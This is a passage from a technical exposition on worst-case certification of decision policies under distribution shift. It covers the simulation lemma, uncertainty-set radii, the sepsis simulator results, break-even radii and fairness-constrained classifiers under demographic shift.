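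If the steps have separate costs that add up, $g(x)$ is $T$ times the cost of a single step, plus a constant. The worst-case total then grows in proportion to $T$, while the worst-case average per step does not change. A long horizon therefore weakens a bound on average cost only when one step affects later ones.

### The discounted case and the simulation lemma

The most lasting effect is a move into a fail-state, also known as an *absorbing* state. Suppose the policy costs nothing in the logged environment, and the adversary can move probability $\varepsilon$ per step into a state that costs 1 forever. After $t$ steps, the chance of having escaped it is $(1-\varepsilon)^t$. With discount factor $\gamma$, the average cost per step is

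$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(1-(1-\varepsilon)^t\big) = 1 - \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)} = \frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)} .$$

The bound equals $x/(1+x)$, where $x = \gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $x$ is 0.99 and the bound is about one half. The average sequence lasts $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, so the bound reaches one half when $\varepsilon$ is roughly one divided by that length.

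This formula is also the tightest possible version of the *simulation lemma*, a standard bound on how much a policy's value can differ between two environments with similar transitions. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced the lemma in 2002 to study exploration. In the notation here, its usual form bounds the difference in average cost by $x$. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) improves this to $x/(1+x)$.

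The usual proof adds $\varepsilon$ at every step to its bound on the probability that the two environments don't share, so after enough steps the bound exceeds 1. Lobel and Parr instead track the *overlap*, the probability that the two environments still share. At least a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the overlap survives each step, so at least $(1-\varepsilon)^t$ remains after $t$ steps. Costs can differ only on the remaining probability, and by at most 1. The absorbing state attains the resulting bound exactly, so no bound that depends only on $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$ can be tighter.

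The last column of the next table gives the largest $\varepsilon$ for which the bound keeps the worst-case cost within 10%, for a policy that has a cost of 5% at every step until the adversary intervenes.

| Discount factor | Average length | Usual lemma, ε = 0.01 | Lobel and Parr, ε = 0.01 | Break-even ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 steps | 4% | 3.8% | 1.4% |
| 0.95 | 20 steps | 19% | 16% | 0.29% |
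| 0.99 | 100 steps | 99% | 50% | 0.056% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 999% | 91% | 0.0056% |

The better proof keeps the bound below 100%, but it barely helps a policy with a small margin. When $x$ is small, $x$ and $x/(1+x)$ are almost equal, so the break-even $\varepsilon$ still shrinks in inverse proportion to the length of the sequence. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) takes Lobel and Parr's result to mean that tighter analysis of the gap won't bring further progress. Improving a certificate therefore requires a better description of what can change in deployment.

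Lobel and Parr's theorem also covers changes in the cost of each step. If only these costs change, each by at most 0.01, the average cost rises by at most one percentage point at any horizon. A change of 0.01 in the transitions can raise it by 50 points at $\gamma = 0.99$.

The lemma assumes the worst case in every state, so the robust Bellman calculation can give a tighter bound. In the two-state hospital, where the harm rate is 2% on stable days and 32% on critical ones, a total variation radius of 0.05 gives $x = 0.2$. The lemma adds one sixth of the 30-point range and bounds the harm rate at 10%, while the Bellman calculation bounds it at 8%.

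### One budget per step or one for the whole trajectory

All these sets give the adversary a new budget at every step. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015) proposes a single budget for the *trajectory*, the full sequence of states. The adversary multiplies each transition probability by some factor, and the product of the factors along any trajectory may not exceed $\eta$. With $\eta = 4$, doubling the probability of one transition leaves a factor of 2 for the rest of the trajectory. The worst-case expected cost then equals the CVaR of the trajectory's total cost at level $1/\eta$.

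Several methods for learning cautious policies use this equivalence, including the one in *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025). *ACReL* (2021) argues that a trajectory budget is more plausible than a limit per step, because the worst possible disturbance can't recur at every step. It adds that a sensible limit per step is hard to choose.

In the 100-step example, the worst case is 14% if the KL radius of 0.01 applies to the whole trajectory, and 56% if it applies separately at every step.

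A trajectory budget is not always tighter. With a density-ratio factor of 2, the trajectory version gives 19% and the per-step version 18%. One failure ends the sequence, so doubling the chance of failure at every step at most doubles the total chance. The trajectory budget helps when harm takes several bad steps in a row, because the per-step factors then multiply.

A lasting shift also uses up a trajectory budget quickly. The KL divergence between whole trajectories is the sum of the divergences at each step, counting only steps that the sequence reaches. In the environment that produces the 56%, the sequence lasts 69 steps on average, so the total divergence is 0.69 nats. A trajectory budget large enough to include that environment brings the bound back to 56%. The 14% is therefore justified only if the change is small over the whole sequence, as with an occasional fault but not with a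 machine that is slightly worse every day.

### The sepsis simulator

Bennett and colleagues tested how fast the bound deteriorates in a more realistic problem, sepsis treatment. They used an existing simulator, a machine-learning model trained to imitate patient records from the MIMIC-III intensive-care database. It has 46 state variables and 24 possible actions. When a patient dies or is discharged, a new one arrives, so the process never ends. The reward is 0 for a death, 1 for a discharge and 0.5 for each step on which treatment continues, and the discount factor is 0.95.

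The logging policy was a reinforcement-learning policy trained for 16,000 steps, to stand in for current good practice. The target policy had only 1,600 steps of training with a different algorithm, to represent a risky new candidate. The log contained 20,000 consecutive transitions. For each $\Lambda$, the researchers ran their estimators five times on this log and took the median, leaving out estimates outside the possible range. The spread is half the distance between the 20th and 80th percentiles. The estimated worst-case rewards were:

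| Λ | Combined estimator | RobustFQE alone | Visitation ratio alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.532 ± 0.008 | 0.546 ± 0.003 | 0.386 ± 0.087 |
| 2 | 0.515 ± 0.036 | 0.454 ± 0.040 | 0.534 ± 0.141 |
| 4 | 0.338 ± 0.086 | 0.381 ± 0.077 | 0.287 ± 0.106 |

If cost is one minus reward, the combined estimates of cost are 0.468, 0.485 and 0.662. The estimate at $\Lambda = 1$ matches simulation, which gives a true reward of 0.532 and so a cost of 0.468. The true worst case at the other values of $\Lambda$ is unknown.

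Bennett and colleagues conclude that the policy is fairly insensitive to shifts of $\Lambda = 2$ and very sensitive to shifts of $\Lambda = 4$. The first conclusion is doubtful. Most steps earn 0.5 whatever the policy does, so the average reward understates differences in survival. A reward of 0.532 means that discharges outnumber deaths by 6.4 per 100 steps, with earlier steps counting more because of discounting. At 0.515 the surplus is 3.0, less than half as large. RobustFQE's estimate of 0.454 would mean about nine more deaths than discharges per 100 steps. At $\Lambda = 2$, the combined estimator's spread of 0.036 is about twice the drop from 0.532 to 0.515. That spread reflects only differences between runs on the same log and doesn't include sampling error.

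The collapse at $\Lambda = 4$ is more convincing, because all three estimates are well below 0.5. At 0.338, deaths would outnumber discharges by 32 per 100 steps, so at least about a third of steps would end in a death. Bennett and colleagues had described values of $\Lambda$ from 1 to 4 as a reasonable range for hidden confounding, but after seeing this result, they say it is unclear whether deviations that large are realistic.

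The value of $\Lambda$ at which such bounds stop being informative varies from problem to problem. In the other sepsis simulator, which Singh and colleagues used, the bound was already close to the cost of a death at $\Lambda = 1.25$.

### Two explanations for a vacuous bound

One explanation is that the uncertainty set is too large. The sepsis result at $\Lambda = 4$ looks like a case of this, since no ordinary intensive-care unit loses a patient on a third of its treatment steps. One can check this by describing the worst-case environment to people who know the field. If they can rule it out for reasons that don't depend on the logs, the set should exclude it.

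The other explanation is that the environment is possible and the logs contain too little evidence about it. In the 100-step example, one can work out how much evidence a certificate would need. For a total risk of at most 10%, the worst-case chance of failure per step must be at most 0.105%. Suppose the target policy has already run for $n$ independent steps without any failure. The 95% upper limit on the logged chance is then about $3/n$, which gives these requirements:

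| What may change at each step | Failure-free steps needed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2,800 |
| Density ratio, Λ = 2 | 5,700 |
| Density ratio, Λ = 4 | 11,400 |
| KL radius 0.01 | About 100 million |
| Total variation 0.01 | No number is enough |

Certifying a policy over a larger uncertainty set takes proportionally more data if the set is defined by a density ratio. If it is defined by total variation, the adversary can add more risk at each step than the limit allows, so no logged data could certify the policy. Someone who believes that one step in 100 may meet conditions unlike anything in the logs should accept that the policy can't be certified rather than shrink the radius until it passes.

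States that are rare in the logs but common in the worst case cause a similar problem. In the hardest examples that He and colleagues construct, such states are $2^{2A}$ times as frequent in the worst case as in the logs, where $A$ is the number of actions. With ten actions, they are about a million times as frequent.

Research on hidden confounding also supports the second explanation. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020) assumes a limit on how strongly a hidden factor can influence each logged decision. Even with this limit, it concludes that evaluation over more than one step is "almost always unreliable." *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022) notes that the 2020 paper obtained informative bounds only when the confounding affected a single step. By contrast, another 2020 paper, by Kallus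 and Zhou, found useful bounds for infinite sequences. The difference probably depends on whether a hidden factor can persist from one step to the next. If it can, a vacuous bound may accurately reflect what the logs can establish.

### Which remedies address which cause

A trajectory budget rules out environments in which every step goes wrong. It also requires less of the logs. If the target policy produced the logs, then under a budget of $\eta = 2$ no state can be more than twice as common in deployment as in the logs, however many bad transitions lead to it.

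Coupled sets address only the first cause, by removing combinations of conditions that can't occur together. To check quickly whether a problem has such links, Grand-Clément suggests looking for a parameter, such as a staffing level, that affects the transitions out of two different states. A shared parameter doesn't tighten the bound in the 100-step example, because a higher chance of failure is worse at every step.

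A state-dependent $\Lambda$ also makes the set smaller. Bennett and colleagues' definition allows a different value for every state and action, although their experiments use a single one. In the two-state hospital, the worst case with $\Lambda = 2$ everywhere was 43.3 harmful events per 100 stays, up from 25. If only the transitions of stable patients can change, the worst case is 37.3. If only those of critical patients can change, it is 28.8. Outside evidence that stable patients deteriorate at similar rates in different hospitals would therefore lower the worst case much more than the same evidence about recovery. It would be a mistake to lower $\Lambda$ in a state because the logs have few rows there, since scarce data doesn't show that the state's transitions stay the same across environments.

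A shorter horizon helps with both causes, because the shift has less time to accumulate and the policy reaches fewer rare states. With a KL radius of 0.01 per step, the policy in the 100-step example could be certified for 12 steps. This is a weaker claim, and it protects people only if someone stops the policy after 12 steps or collects new evidence before letting it continue. Lowering the discount factor only in the analysis tightens the bound without making anyone safer. Going from 0.99 to 0.95 reduces the absorbing-state bound from 50% to 16%, but it cuts the weight on harm 50 steps ahead from 61% to 8%.

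## Choosing the size of the uncertainty set

In the running example, a policy with a logged harm rate of 5% meets its 10% limit at any KL radius up to 0.021 nats and fails at any larger one, so the result depends on the radius chosen. A log from one hospital cannot determine the radius by itself, because it is equally consistent with a second hospital being identical or very different. Every method of choosing a radius therefore adds something from outside the log, such as data from other places, an assumption about how environments vary, or a judgment about what is tolerable.

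### Radii for sampling error and radii for shift

Much of the work on distributionally robust optimisation uses uncertainty sets to cover sampling error rather than distribution shift, with a radius that shrinks as the sample grows.

Wang and colleagues, who place a Wasserstein ball around each state's logged distribution of actions and next states, treat both purposes in one paper. To cover sampling error in the logged environment, they set the radius for state $s$ to

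$$\rho_s = D\,\sqrt{\frac{2\,t_s}{n_s}},$$

where $n_s$ is the number of logged rows that start in that state, $D$ is the largest distance between any two pairs of action and next state, and $t_s$ depends on the confidence level. To cover a changed environment, they make $\rho_s$ a constant, because more data about the past does not bring the past any closer to the future.

Confusing the two makes a certificate worthless. For a yes-or-no cost with a logged rate of $p$ and no change of policy, put a KL radius of $1.35/n$ into the square-root formula for small radii:

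$$p + \sqrt{2\cdot\frac{1.35}{n}\cdot p(1-p)} \;=\; p + 1.64\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} .$$

This is just the ordinary 95% upper confidence bound for the logged environment. Compare it with a fixed radius of 0.2 nats plus a 95% margin for sampling error:

| Rows | Bound with radius 1.35/n | Bound with radius 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.2% | 26.1% |
| 100,000 | 5.1% | 23.9% |
| 10 million | 5.0% | 23.6% |

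At the hospital where 30% of patients are frail, the harm rate is 11%. The bounds in the middle column are all below that, and they fall further below it as the log grows. The shrinking radius drops below 0.021 once the log has about 65 rows, so the policy would pass on almost any log with an estimate of 5%.

The two kinds of radius are easy to confuse because papers call both "data-driven". *Local-discrepancy ambiguity sets for distributionally robust optimization* (2026), for example, simulates samples from candidate distributions and finds how large a set around each sample must be to contain the distribution that produced it. The resulting radius does not measure how much a second hospital might differ. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) trains models to predict both the centre and the radius of the set, and points out that the usual argument requires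 only that the set contain the unknown distribution with a known probability. For a certificate, the unknown distribution is the one at deployment, so the probability has to come from data about changes of environment.

*Decision-Dependent Distributionally Robust Optimization with Application to Dynamic Pricing* (2025) comes closer to a radius for shift, but covers only shifts that the decision itself causes. Its radius is the sum of a term that depends on the confidence level and a term proportional to the largest distance between a possible decision and the nearest one already tried. More rows from the same decisions leave the second term unchanged.

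### Measuring how much past environments differ

If data from several environments exist, one can measure how far apart they are. Blanchet and colleagues did this for the Michigan voting data, to find a plausible radius for a policy that moves to a new city. Their procedure has five steps:

1. From the cities in the training data, draw 20% at random. Call the distribution of their voters $P^{20}$ and that of the remaining voters $P^{80}$.
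2. Group features such as year of birth into broader categories, and estimate the KL divergence between the two distributions of features.
3. For each action, fit one logistic regression of voting on the features in each set of cities. Use the fitted models to estimate how far the outcomes diverge for people with the same features, and average this over the voters in $P^{20}$.
4. Add the two parts to get $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P^{20}\,\|\,P^{80})$.
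5. Repeat with 100 random splits.

About 90% of the 100 estimates were below 0.2.

The grouping in step 2 keeps the KL divergence finite when a birth year appears only in the smaller set. It also lowers the divergence because it removes differences within each group, so the radius depends on the choice of groups.

Sampling noise pushes the estimate up. Two random samples from the same population never match exactly, and with $K$ categories the estimated divergence between them averages about

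$$\frac{K-1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right).$$

With roughly 36,000 and 144,000 voters and 1,000 categories, this comes to 0.017 nats, nearly the entire break-even radius in the running example.

A larger problem has the opposite effect and makes the radius too small. The procedure compares an average over about 20 cities with an average over about 80, but the policy will be deployed in a single city, and averages differ much less than individual cities do. If cities deviate from a common pattern independently and by small amounts, the squared difference between the two averages is proportional to 1/20 + 1/80, or about 0.06, while the squared difference between one city and the average of the other hundred is proportional to 1 + 1/100, or about 1. KL divergence grows with the square of a small shift, so the radius for a single city should be about 16 times as large. The 100 splits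 also reuse the same cities, so a radius that covers 90% of splits won't necessarily cover 90% of future cities.

Blanchet and colleagues call the choice of radius "more a managerial decision" than a scientific procedure, and they do not present 0.2 as a finding about the next city. The choice, they say, depends on the decision-maker's aversion to risk and view of the new environment. They add that estimating the radius from data works well if the new environment differs from the old ones in the way the old ones differ from each other.

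### Nineteen past environments

That last condition has a precise version. Suppose that $m$ past hospitals and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning that any ordering of them is equally likely. Measure the distance from the logged environment to each. The new hospital is then as likely as any of the others to be the farthest away, so the probability that it lies beyond all the past ones is $1/(m+1)$. To keep this at or below 5%, one needs

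$$\frac{1}{m+1} \le 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m \ge 19 .$$

With 19 past hospitals, the radius is the largest of their distances. With 39 it is the second largest, and with 99 the fifth largest. With five, even the largest distance has only an 83% chance of covering the next hospital. These counts exclude the hospital that supplied the logs, because its distance from itself is zero.

Duchi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios*, apply this argument to prediction errors instead of distances. In one application, they measure brain chemicals with electrodes and treat each electrode as an environment because each behaves a little differently. They fit a predictor on some environments, find how wide its prediction intervals would have to be in each of the others, and take the $\lceil 0.95\,(m+1)\rceil$-th smallest width. The guarantee needs no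 assumption about the shape of any distribution. The intervals were sometimes too wide in their experiments, so they narrowed them by rescaling with a little information from the new environment.

Nineteen past hospitals is the minimum. The 95% is an average over possible sets of past hospitals, and an unlucky set gives a radius that is too small. In about one in seven sets of 19, the largest distance covers fewer than 90% of hospitals. Being 95% confident of covering 95% of hospitals requires 59 past hospitals. The risk that the radius is too small also adds to the risk that the confidence bound fails. Keeping the total risk at 5%, with 2.5% for each, requires 39 past hospitals. With exactly 19, a single infinite KL estimate makes the radius infinite.

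Nobody can verify exchangeability for a hospital that has sent no data. The assumption is doubtful when the hospital wants the new policy because its patients are unusual, or when conditions have been drifting in one direction for years.

Nineteen environments with recorded outcomes may also make the uncertainty set unnecessary, because one could estimate the target policy's harm rate in each and use the highest as the bound for the next environment. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) takes a step in this direction by choosing the radius based on how often the resulting bound held on test batches rather than on a distance. It searches radii up to those large enough to allow any distribution, because an upper limit that shrank with the sample size could exclude the radius needed for an error that persists as the sample grows.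 The paper also notes that covering the average of a finite batch is not the same as covering the population mean.

For a yes-or-no cost, the smallest radius that would have covered every past hospital gives a worst-case harm rate equal to the highest past rate, if that is above the logged one. The set is useful when the past hospitals have no usable data on the target policy. One can then find the radius that would have covered the old policy's harm rate at every past hospital and apply it to the target policy. This assumes that the target policy's harm rate is no more sensitive to the hospital than the old policy's was.

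*Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) adapts the radius to current conditions. It bases the radius on a high quantile of past forecast errors, fitted conditional on what can be observed at the time, so the set grows in turbulent periods. But each error is the distance between one outcome and its forecast, and outcomes scatter around a forecast even if the environment never changes. The radius therefore reflects ordinary randomness as well as shift.

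### Predicting hidden shift from visible shift

Few people have 19 comparable environments, but many know the recorded features of the population they are about to serve. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, asked whether the visible change in those features predicts the size of the hidden change in outcomes. They used two projects in which many laboratories repeated the same psychology experiments, with 680 studies at 65 sites on 25 hypotheses. For every pair of sites, they tried to predict the result at the second site from the full data at the first and the participants' features at the second.

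Adjusting for the features was not enough. Intervals that assumed a pure covariate shift contained the actual result much less often than the intended 95%, and sometimes less often than intervals that ignored the shift altogether. But the remaining shift was usually no larger than the visible one, once the researchers had put both on a common scale. With $L$ recorded features, they measure the visible shift by

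$$h = \sqrt{\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac{\big(\mathbb{E}_{P}[X_\ell]-\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[X_\ell]\big)^2}{\mathrm{Var}_{P_0}(X_\ell)}} .$$

The corresponding upper bound on a policy's cost is the covariate-adjusted estimate plus $h$ times the standard deviation of cost among patients with the same features.

One model assumes that many small, independent random changes make some kinds of people more common and others less common. Every standardised average then moves by a similar amount, so the unrecorded averages have probably moved about as far as the recorded ones.

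In the young/old example, if the share of old patients rises from 20% to 25%, $h$ is 0.05/0.4 = 0.125. The adjusted harm rate is 5.5% and the margin is 0.125 × 21.4 = 2.7 points, so the bound is 8.2%. The bound reaches 10% when 28% of patients are old. If outcomes within each age group could not change, it would not reach 10% until 70% of patients were old.

In the experiments, this rule gave the intended coverage in most cases. Worst-case intervals over a KL ball with a radius calibrated on data did too, but they were much wider. These intervals allow for the shift within the ball that changes the result most, and the real shifts were not directed that way. When Jin and colleagues instead calibrated the ratio of hidden to visible shift on other hypotheses tested at the same sites, coverage was again close to 95%. This is encouraging for calibrating on an old policy and certifying a new one.

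The researchers limit their conclusion to settings like these, where everyone tried to run the same study on similar people. The model may not apply if one study recruits university students and another only middle-aged people, or if one of the settings is a hospital that specialises in elderly patients.

### Using subsets of a single log

With only one log and no other information, one can still measure how much the cost varies within it. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, search the validation data for the subsets on which a predictor does worst, and choose an f-divergence radius large enough to cover them. They reason that future data could shift at least as much as the data already vary. Their motivation was that when researchers built new test sets for two well-known image collections by following the original procedures, published accuracies fell by between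 3% and 15% on one and by more than 11% on the other.

The search needs a minimum subset size, since the worst subset of all is a single bad case. Cauchois and colleagues study prediction sets, but the idea carries over to a harm rate. In the young/old example, with subsets defined by age, the choice of size decides the answer:

| Smallest subset allowed | Worst harm rate | Matching KL radius | Limit of 10% |
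|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of patients | 7% | 0.004 | Pass |
| 28.6% of patients | 10% | 0.021 | Break-even |
| 20% of patients | 13% | 0.048 | Fail |

The method replaces an arbitrary radius in nats with an arbitrary subset size, which is easier to discuss with a doctor. Nothing in the log connects either number to the second hospital. Cauchois and colleagues describe their way of estimating the shift as heuristic, and their coverage theorem gives the full guarantee only if the true shift is within the radius.

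### Fixing a price

Blanchet and colleagues suggest another approach, which treats robustness as insurance and sets the radius by how much reward one is willing to give up for it. For each radius, the method finds the policy with the highest worst-case reward. The *price of robustness* is the gap between the best ordinary reward and this worst-case reward. The user sets a budget for this price and chooses the largest radius that stays within it. If the environment does not change, the robust policy loses less than the budget, because its reward in the logged environment is higher than its worst case.

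This makes sense for choosing among policies. Suppose policy A causes a harm of cost 1 in 5% of cases, while policy B causes a milder harm of cost 0.3 in 18.3% of cases, for an average cost of 5.5%. The smallest shift that raises the average cost to 10% is 0.021 nats for A and 0.064 nats for B. B's average cost in the logged environment is half a percentage point higher than A's, but B can withstand about three times the shift.

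Setting the radius from a budget is circular when certifying one fixed policy. The natural budget is the margin between the estimated cost and the limit, which is five points in the running example. The largest radius within that budget is 0.021, and the policy passes at that radius. Any policy with an estimate below its limit would pass in the same way. The budget depends on how much extra cost someone will accept, and it contains no information about where the policy will run.

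*Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) examines how a wrong radius affects a learned decision. It compares robust optimisation with *robust satisficing*, which sets a target cost and limits how fast the cost can exceed it as the shift grows. Satisficing could do better when the radius was far too small. Robust optimisation did better once the radius exceeded the true shift, but deteriorated again when the radius became much too large. One of the paper's applications is stock planning when demand is known to rise by an unknown amount, a common situation.

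A certificate can take the satisficing form too. The Donsker–Varadhan inequality behind the KL dual holds for every environment at once, so no radius is necessary. With $\alpha = 1.34$, the running example gives

$$\text{harm rate in } P \;\le\; 7.2\% + 1.34 \times D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_0).$$

The bound rises by 1.34 percentage points for each additional 0.01 nats. Because a single line covers every shift, the bound is 7.2% instead of 5% when the environment does not change. It is tight only at 0.021 nats, where it equals 10%.

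### The break-even radius

The *break-even radius* turns the problem around. Instead of choosing a shift and computing the cost, one starts from the cost limit $\tau$ and computes the smallest shift that reaches it. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, call this quantity *stability* and argue that people find it easier to name a tolerable loss than a plausible KL radius. Its dual formula needs a search over one number:

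$$\delta^* = \sup_{\lambda \ge 0}\Big\{\lambda\tau - \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda C}\big]\Big\}.$$

In the running example, the best $\lambda$ is 0.747, so $\delta^* = 0.0747 - \log 1.0556 = 0.021$. If the logs come from another policy, a self-normalised weighted average can replace the expectation.

The estimate also needs a confidence limit. With 1,000 rows and no change of policy, the upper limit on the logged harm rate is 6.1%, which gives a break-even radius of only 0.011. With 100,000 rows, the radius is 0.020. Unbounded costs can make estimation much harder. Namkoong and colleagues show that for exponentially distributed costs, the error no longer shrinks at the usual $1/\sqrt n$ rate once the cost limit is more than twice the average cost. At four times the average, halving the error requires about 16 times as much data.

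They also tested whether stability predicts performance under shifts. Two models that predict people's use of healthcare had nearly the same accuracy on data from 2015, but their accuracy diverged sharply in later years. In this problem and a queueing problem, the most stable designs kept performing well under a range of real and simulated shifts.

A break-even radius is useful only when compared with the size of shift that is plausible. Sensitivity analysis in causal inference uses a similar comparison. Researchers found it credible that smoking causes lung cancer partly because an unrecorded factor would have had to be implausibly strong to explain the association. Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, report $s = e^{-\delta^*}$, where $\delta^*$ is the break-even radius, so $s$ is close to 1 if a tiny shift can overturn a conclusion. From experience, they suggest treating values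 above 0.6 as a sign of instability, which corresponds to a break-even radius below 0.51 nats, but they add that the threshold should depend on the shift one expects.

By that rule the policy in the running example is very unstable, with $s = 0.98$. Gupta and Rothenhäusler also define a version in which only one named variable may shift. In the young/old example, a change in the age mix alone breaks the limit only when old patients reach 70%. That is a shift of 0.58 nats and gives $s = 0.56$, so the same policy is stable under this definition.

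In the voting data, groups of Michigan cities typically differed by up to about 0.2 nats, roughly ten times the policy's break-even radius of 0.021. If hospitals differ as much, a joint KL ball cannot certify this policy. The policy would need a logged harm rate of about 0.55% for its break-even radius to reach 0.2.

It does not follow that a shift of 0.2 nats would break the limit. Most of a divergence may concern features that have little to do with harm, as the two hospital examples show:

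| Change | Divergence between patient populations | Divergence in harm alone | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frail patients from 10% to 30% | 0.154 | 0.029 | 11% |
| Old patients from 20% to 60% | 0.38 | 0.014 | 9% |

Measured by the shift in patients, the second change is more than twice as large as the first, yet only the first breaks the limit. The break-even radius of 0.021 separates the two correctly when compared with the divergence in harm alone, but measuring that divergence requires outcomes from the new hospital. Without those outcomes, a reference shift rules out failure if it is below the break-even radius and leaves failure possible if it is above.

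Comparing the sizes of uncertainty sets across different kinds of cost is also misleading. Doubling the average takes 0.021 nats for a yes-or-no harm with a 5% rate, but 0.31 nats for an exponentially distributed cost. The first figure is smaller because a rare event can double in frequency with little change to the distribution.

### Choosing after seeing the result

With all these methods, an analyst can adjust the radius after seeing the bound. An analyst who wants the policy to pass can merge more categories, use the median difference between cities instead of the 90th percentile, leave out an unusual hospital, or raise the minimum subset size from 20% to 30%. Each change is easy to defend on its own. Even Bennett and colleagues, who had no stake in their sepsis policy, questioned their range for $\Lambda$ only after the bound had collapsed.

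Published experiments can make the choice look easier than it is. Wang and colleagues built the future environment in simulation and tuned their radii until the worst-case value was a valid bound there. They also kept the changes small, because large ones made the bounds too conservative to be useful. This is fine for testing whether an estimator converges, but a hospital can't tune its radius against the future environment or choose how much that environment changes. Training can also invalidate a calibrated radius. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* first fits its radius to past errors and then fine-tunes it to improve the resulting decisions, with one penalty that keeps the radius from growing and another that keeps it from collapsing. After fine-tuning, the original quantile no longer guarantees coverage.

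The simplest protection is to write down the distance, the categories, the past environments and the percentile before anybody computes the bound. Reporting a break-even radius avoids the need to choose a radius, but somebody who already knows that the break-even radius is 0.021 may be tempted to look for reference shifts of 0.01 to make the policy look safe. The reference shifts should therefore also be chosen beforehand. Sometimes a surprising bound reveals a mistake in the set, such as a combination of conditions that cannot occur. Removing that combination is legitimate if the reason concerns the environment and would have been just as convincing had the policy passed.

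## From a worst-case estimate to a pass or fail decision

A hospital that has to decide whether to run a policy needs a yes or a no. For a single decision with a yes-or-no harm, the procedure has five steps:

1. Before computing anything about the target policy, write down the cost, the limit, the uncertainty set with its radius, and the error probability. The error probability is the accepted chance of passing a policy whose worst-case cost is above the limit.
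2. Estimate the policy's harm rate in the logged environment, and compute the effective sample size from the weights.
3. Compute an upper confidence bound on that rate.
4. Put the upper bound into the worst-case formula for the set, and compare the result with the limit.
5. Report the break-even radius, whether the policy passed or failed.

Suppose the hospital has chosen a density-ratio bound of $\Lambda = 1.5$ and an error probability of 5%. The estimated harm rate is 5% and the effective sample size is 2,000, so the standard error is 0.49 percentage points and the upper bound is 5% + 1.645 × 0.49% = 5.8%. Harm this rare can become at most $\Lambda$ times as common, so the worst case is at most 1.5 × 5.8% = 8.7%, and the policy passes the 10% limit. At $\Lambda = 2$ the worst case would be 11.6%, and the policy would fail. The largest $\Lambda$ at which it passes is 10/5.8 = 1.72.

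More data raises the break-even value, but only up to a point:

| Effective sample | Upper bound on the logged rate | Break-even Λ |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 6.6% | 1.51 |
| 2,000 | 5.8% | 1.72 |
| 10,000 | 5.4% | 1.87 |
| 100,000 | 5.1% | 1.96 |

If the estimate stays at 5%, no log is large enough to certify the policy at $\Lambda = 2$, so a hospital that considers shifts of that size plausible needs a safer policy.

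Failing the test doesn't prove that a policy is dangerous. With 2,000 rows, the lower 95% bound on the logged rate is 4.2%, so $\Lambda$ must be above 2.38 before we can conclude that the worst case exceeds 10%. If $\Lambda$ is between 1.72 and 2.38, we can't tell from the log whether it does.

### Why the two steps can be chained

Step 4 puts a confidence bound into a formula meant for the true rate. This is valid because, with a yes-or-no cost, the worst case depends only on the logged harm rate $p$:

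$$h(p) = \min\Big\{\Lambda p,\; 1 - \frac{1-p}{\Lambda}\Big\}.$$

The first term limits how common harm can become. The second applies when harm is already common, and comes from the rule that the absence of harm must keep at least $1/\Lambda$ of its probability. Both terms rise with $p$. If $U$ is the upper confidence bound, then $h(p) \le h(U)$ whenever $p \le U$, so

$$\Pr\big(h(p) \le h(U)\big) \ge \Pr(p \le U) \ge 1-\delta .$$

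The second step is arithmetic and uses none of the error probability. The same argument works for KL, chi-square and total variation sets. With $U$ = 5.8%, the break-even KL radius is 0.013 nats, compared with 0.021 nats for the estimate alone.

A single bound on $p$ also covers every radius $\Lambda$, so an analyst can compute the worst case at ten radii without weakening the 95% confidence. But choosing a radius because the policy passes there gives no reason to believe that the second hospital lies inside the set with that radius.

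Chaining is also safe for graded costs between 0 and 1, though it can be loose. Replacing each cost $c$ with a coin flip that produces harm with probability $c$ keeps the average cost the same in every environment and cannot increase the divergence between environments, so $h(U)$ is still an upper bound. In the earlier example with mild and severe harm, chaining would give a break-even KL radius of 0.021 instead of the correct 0.034. If the adversary gets a new budget at every step of a sequence, the overall harm rate is not enough, and certification requires a confidence bound on the worst case itself.

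### A test for classifiers whose population may change

The 95% confidence applies to one policy, fixed in advance. If a hospital tests 20 policies that should all fail, each on its own log and each with a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. A similar problem arises if the hospital picks the best-looking policy using the same data that will certify it.

*Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) addresses both this problem and a change of population. Its algorithm, Shifty, trains classifiers that must satisfy a fairness limit. Suppose a lender must keep the gap between men's and women's approval rates within 10 percentage points. Its model approves 30% of older women and 60% of everyone else, whatever their age or sex. If 20% of applicants of each sex are older, the gap is 6 points. If 50% are older, the gap is 15 points,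 even though the model has not changed.

Shifty assumes that the groups' shares of the population may change while the distribution of features and outcomes within each group stays the same. The user supplies either the new shares or an interval for each share. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Split the data into two parts.
2. On the first part, train a candidate model that looks likely to pass the test.
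3. On the second part, compute an upper confidence bound on the model's unfairness, with each group reweighted to its new share. If the user gave intervals, search them for the shares that make this bound highest.
4. Return the model if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

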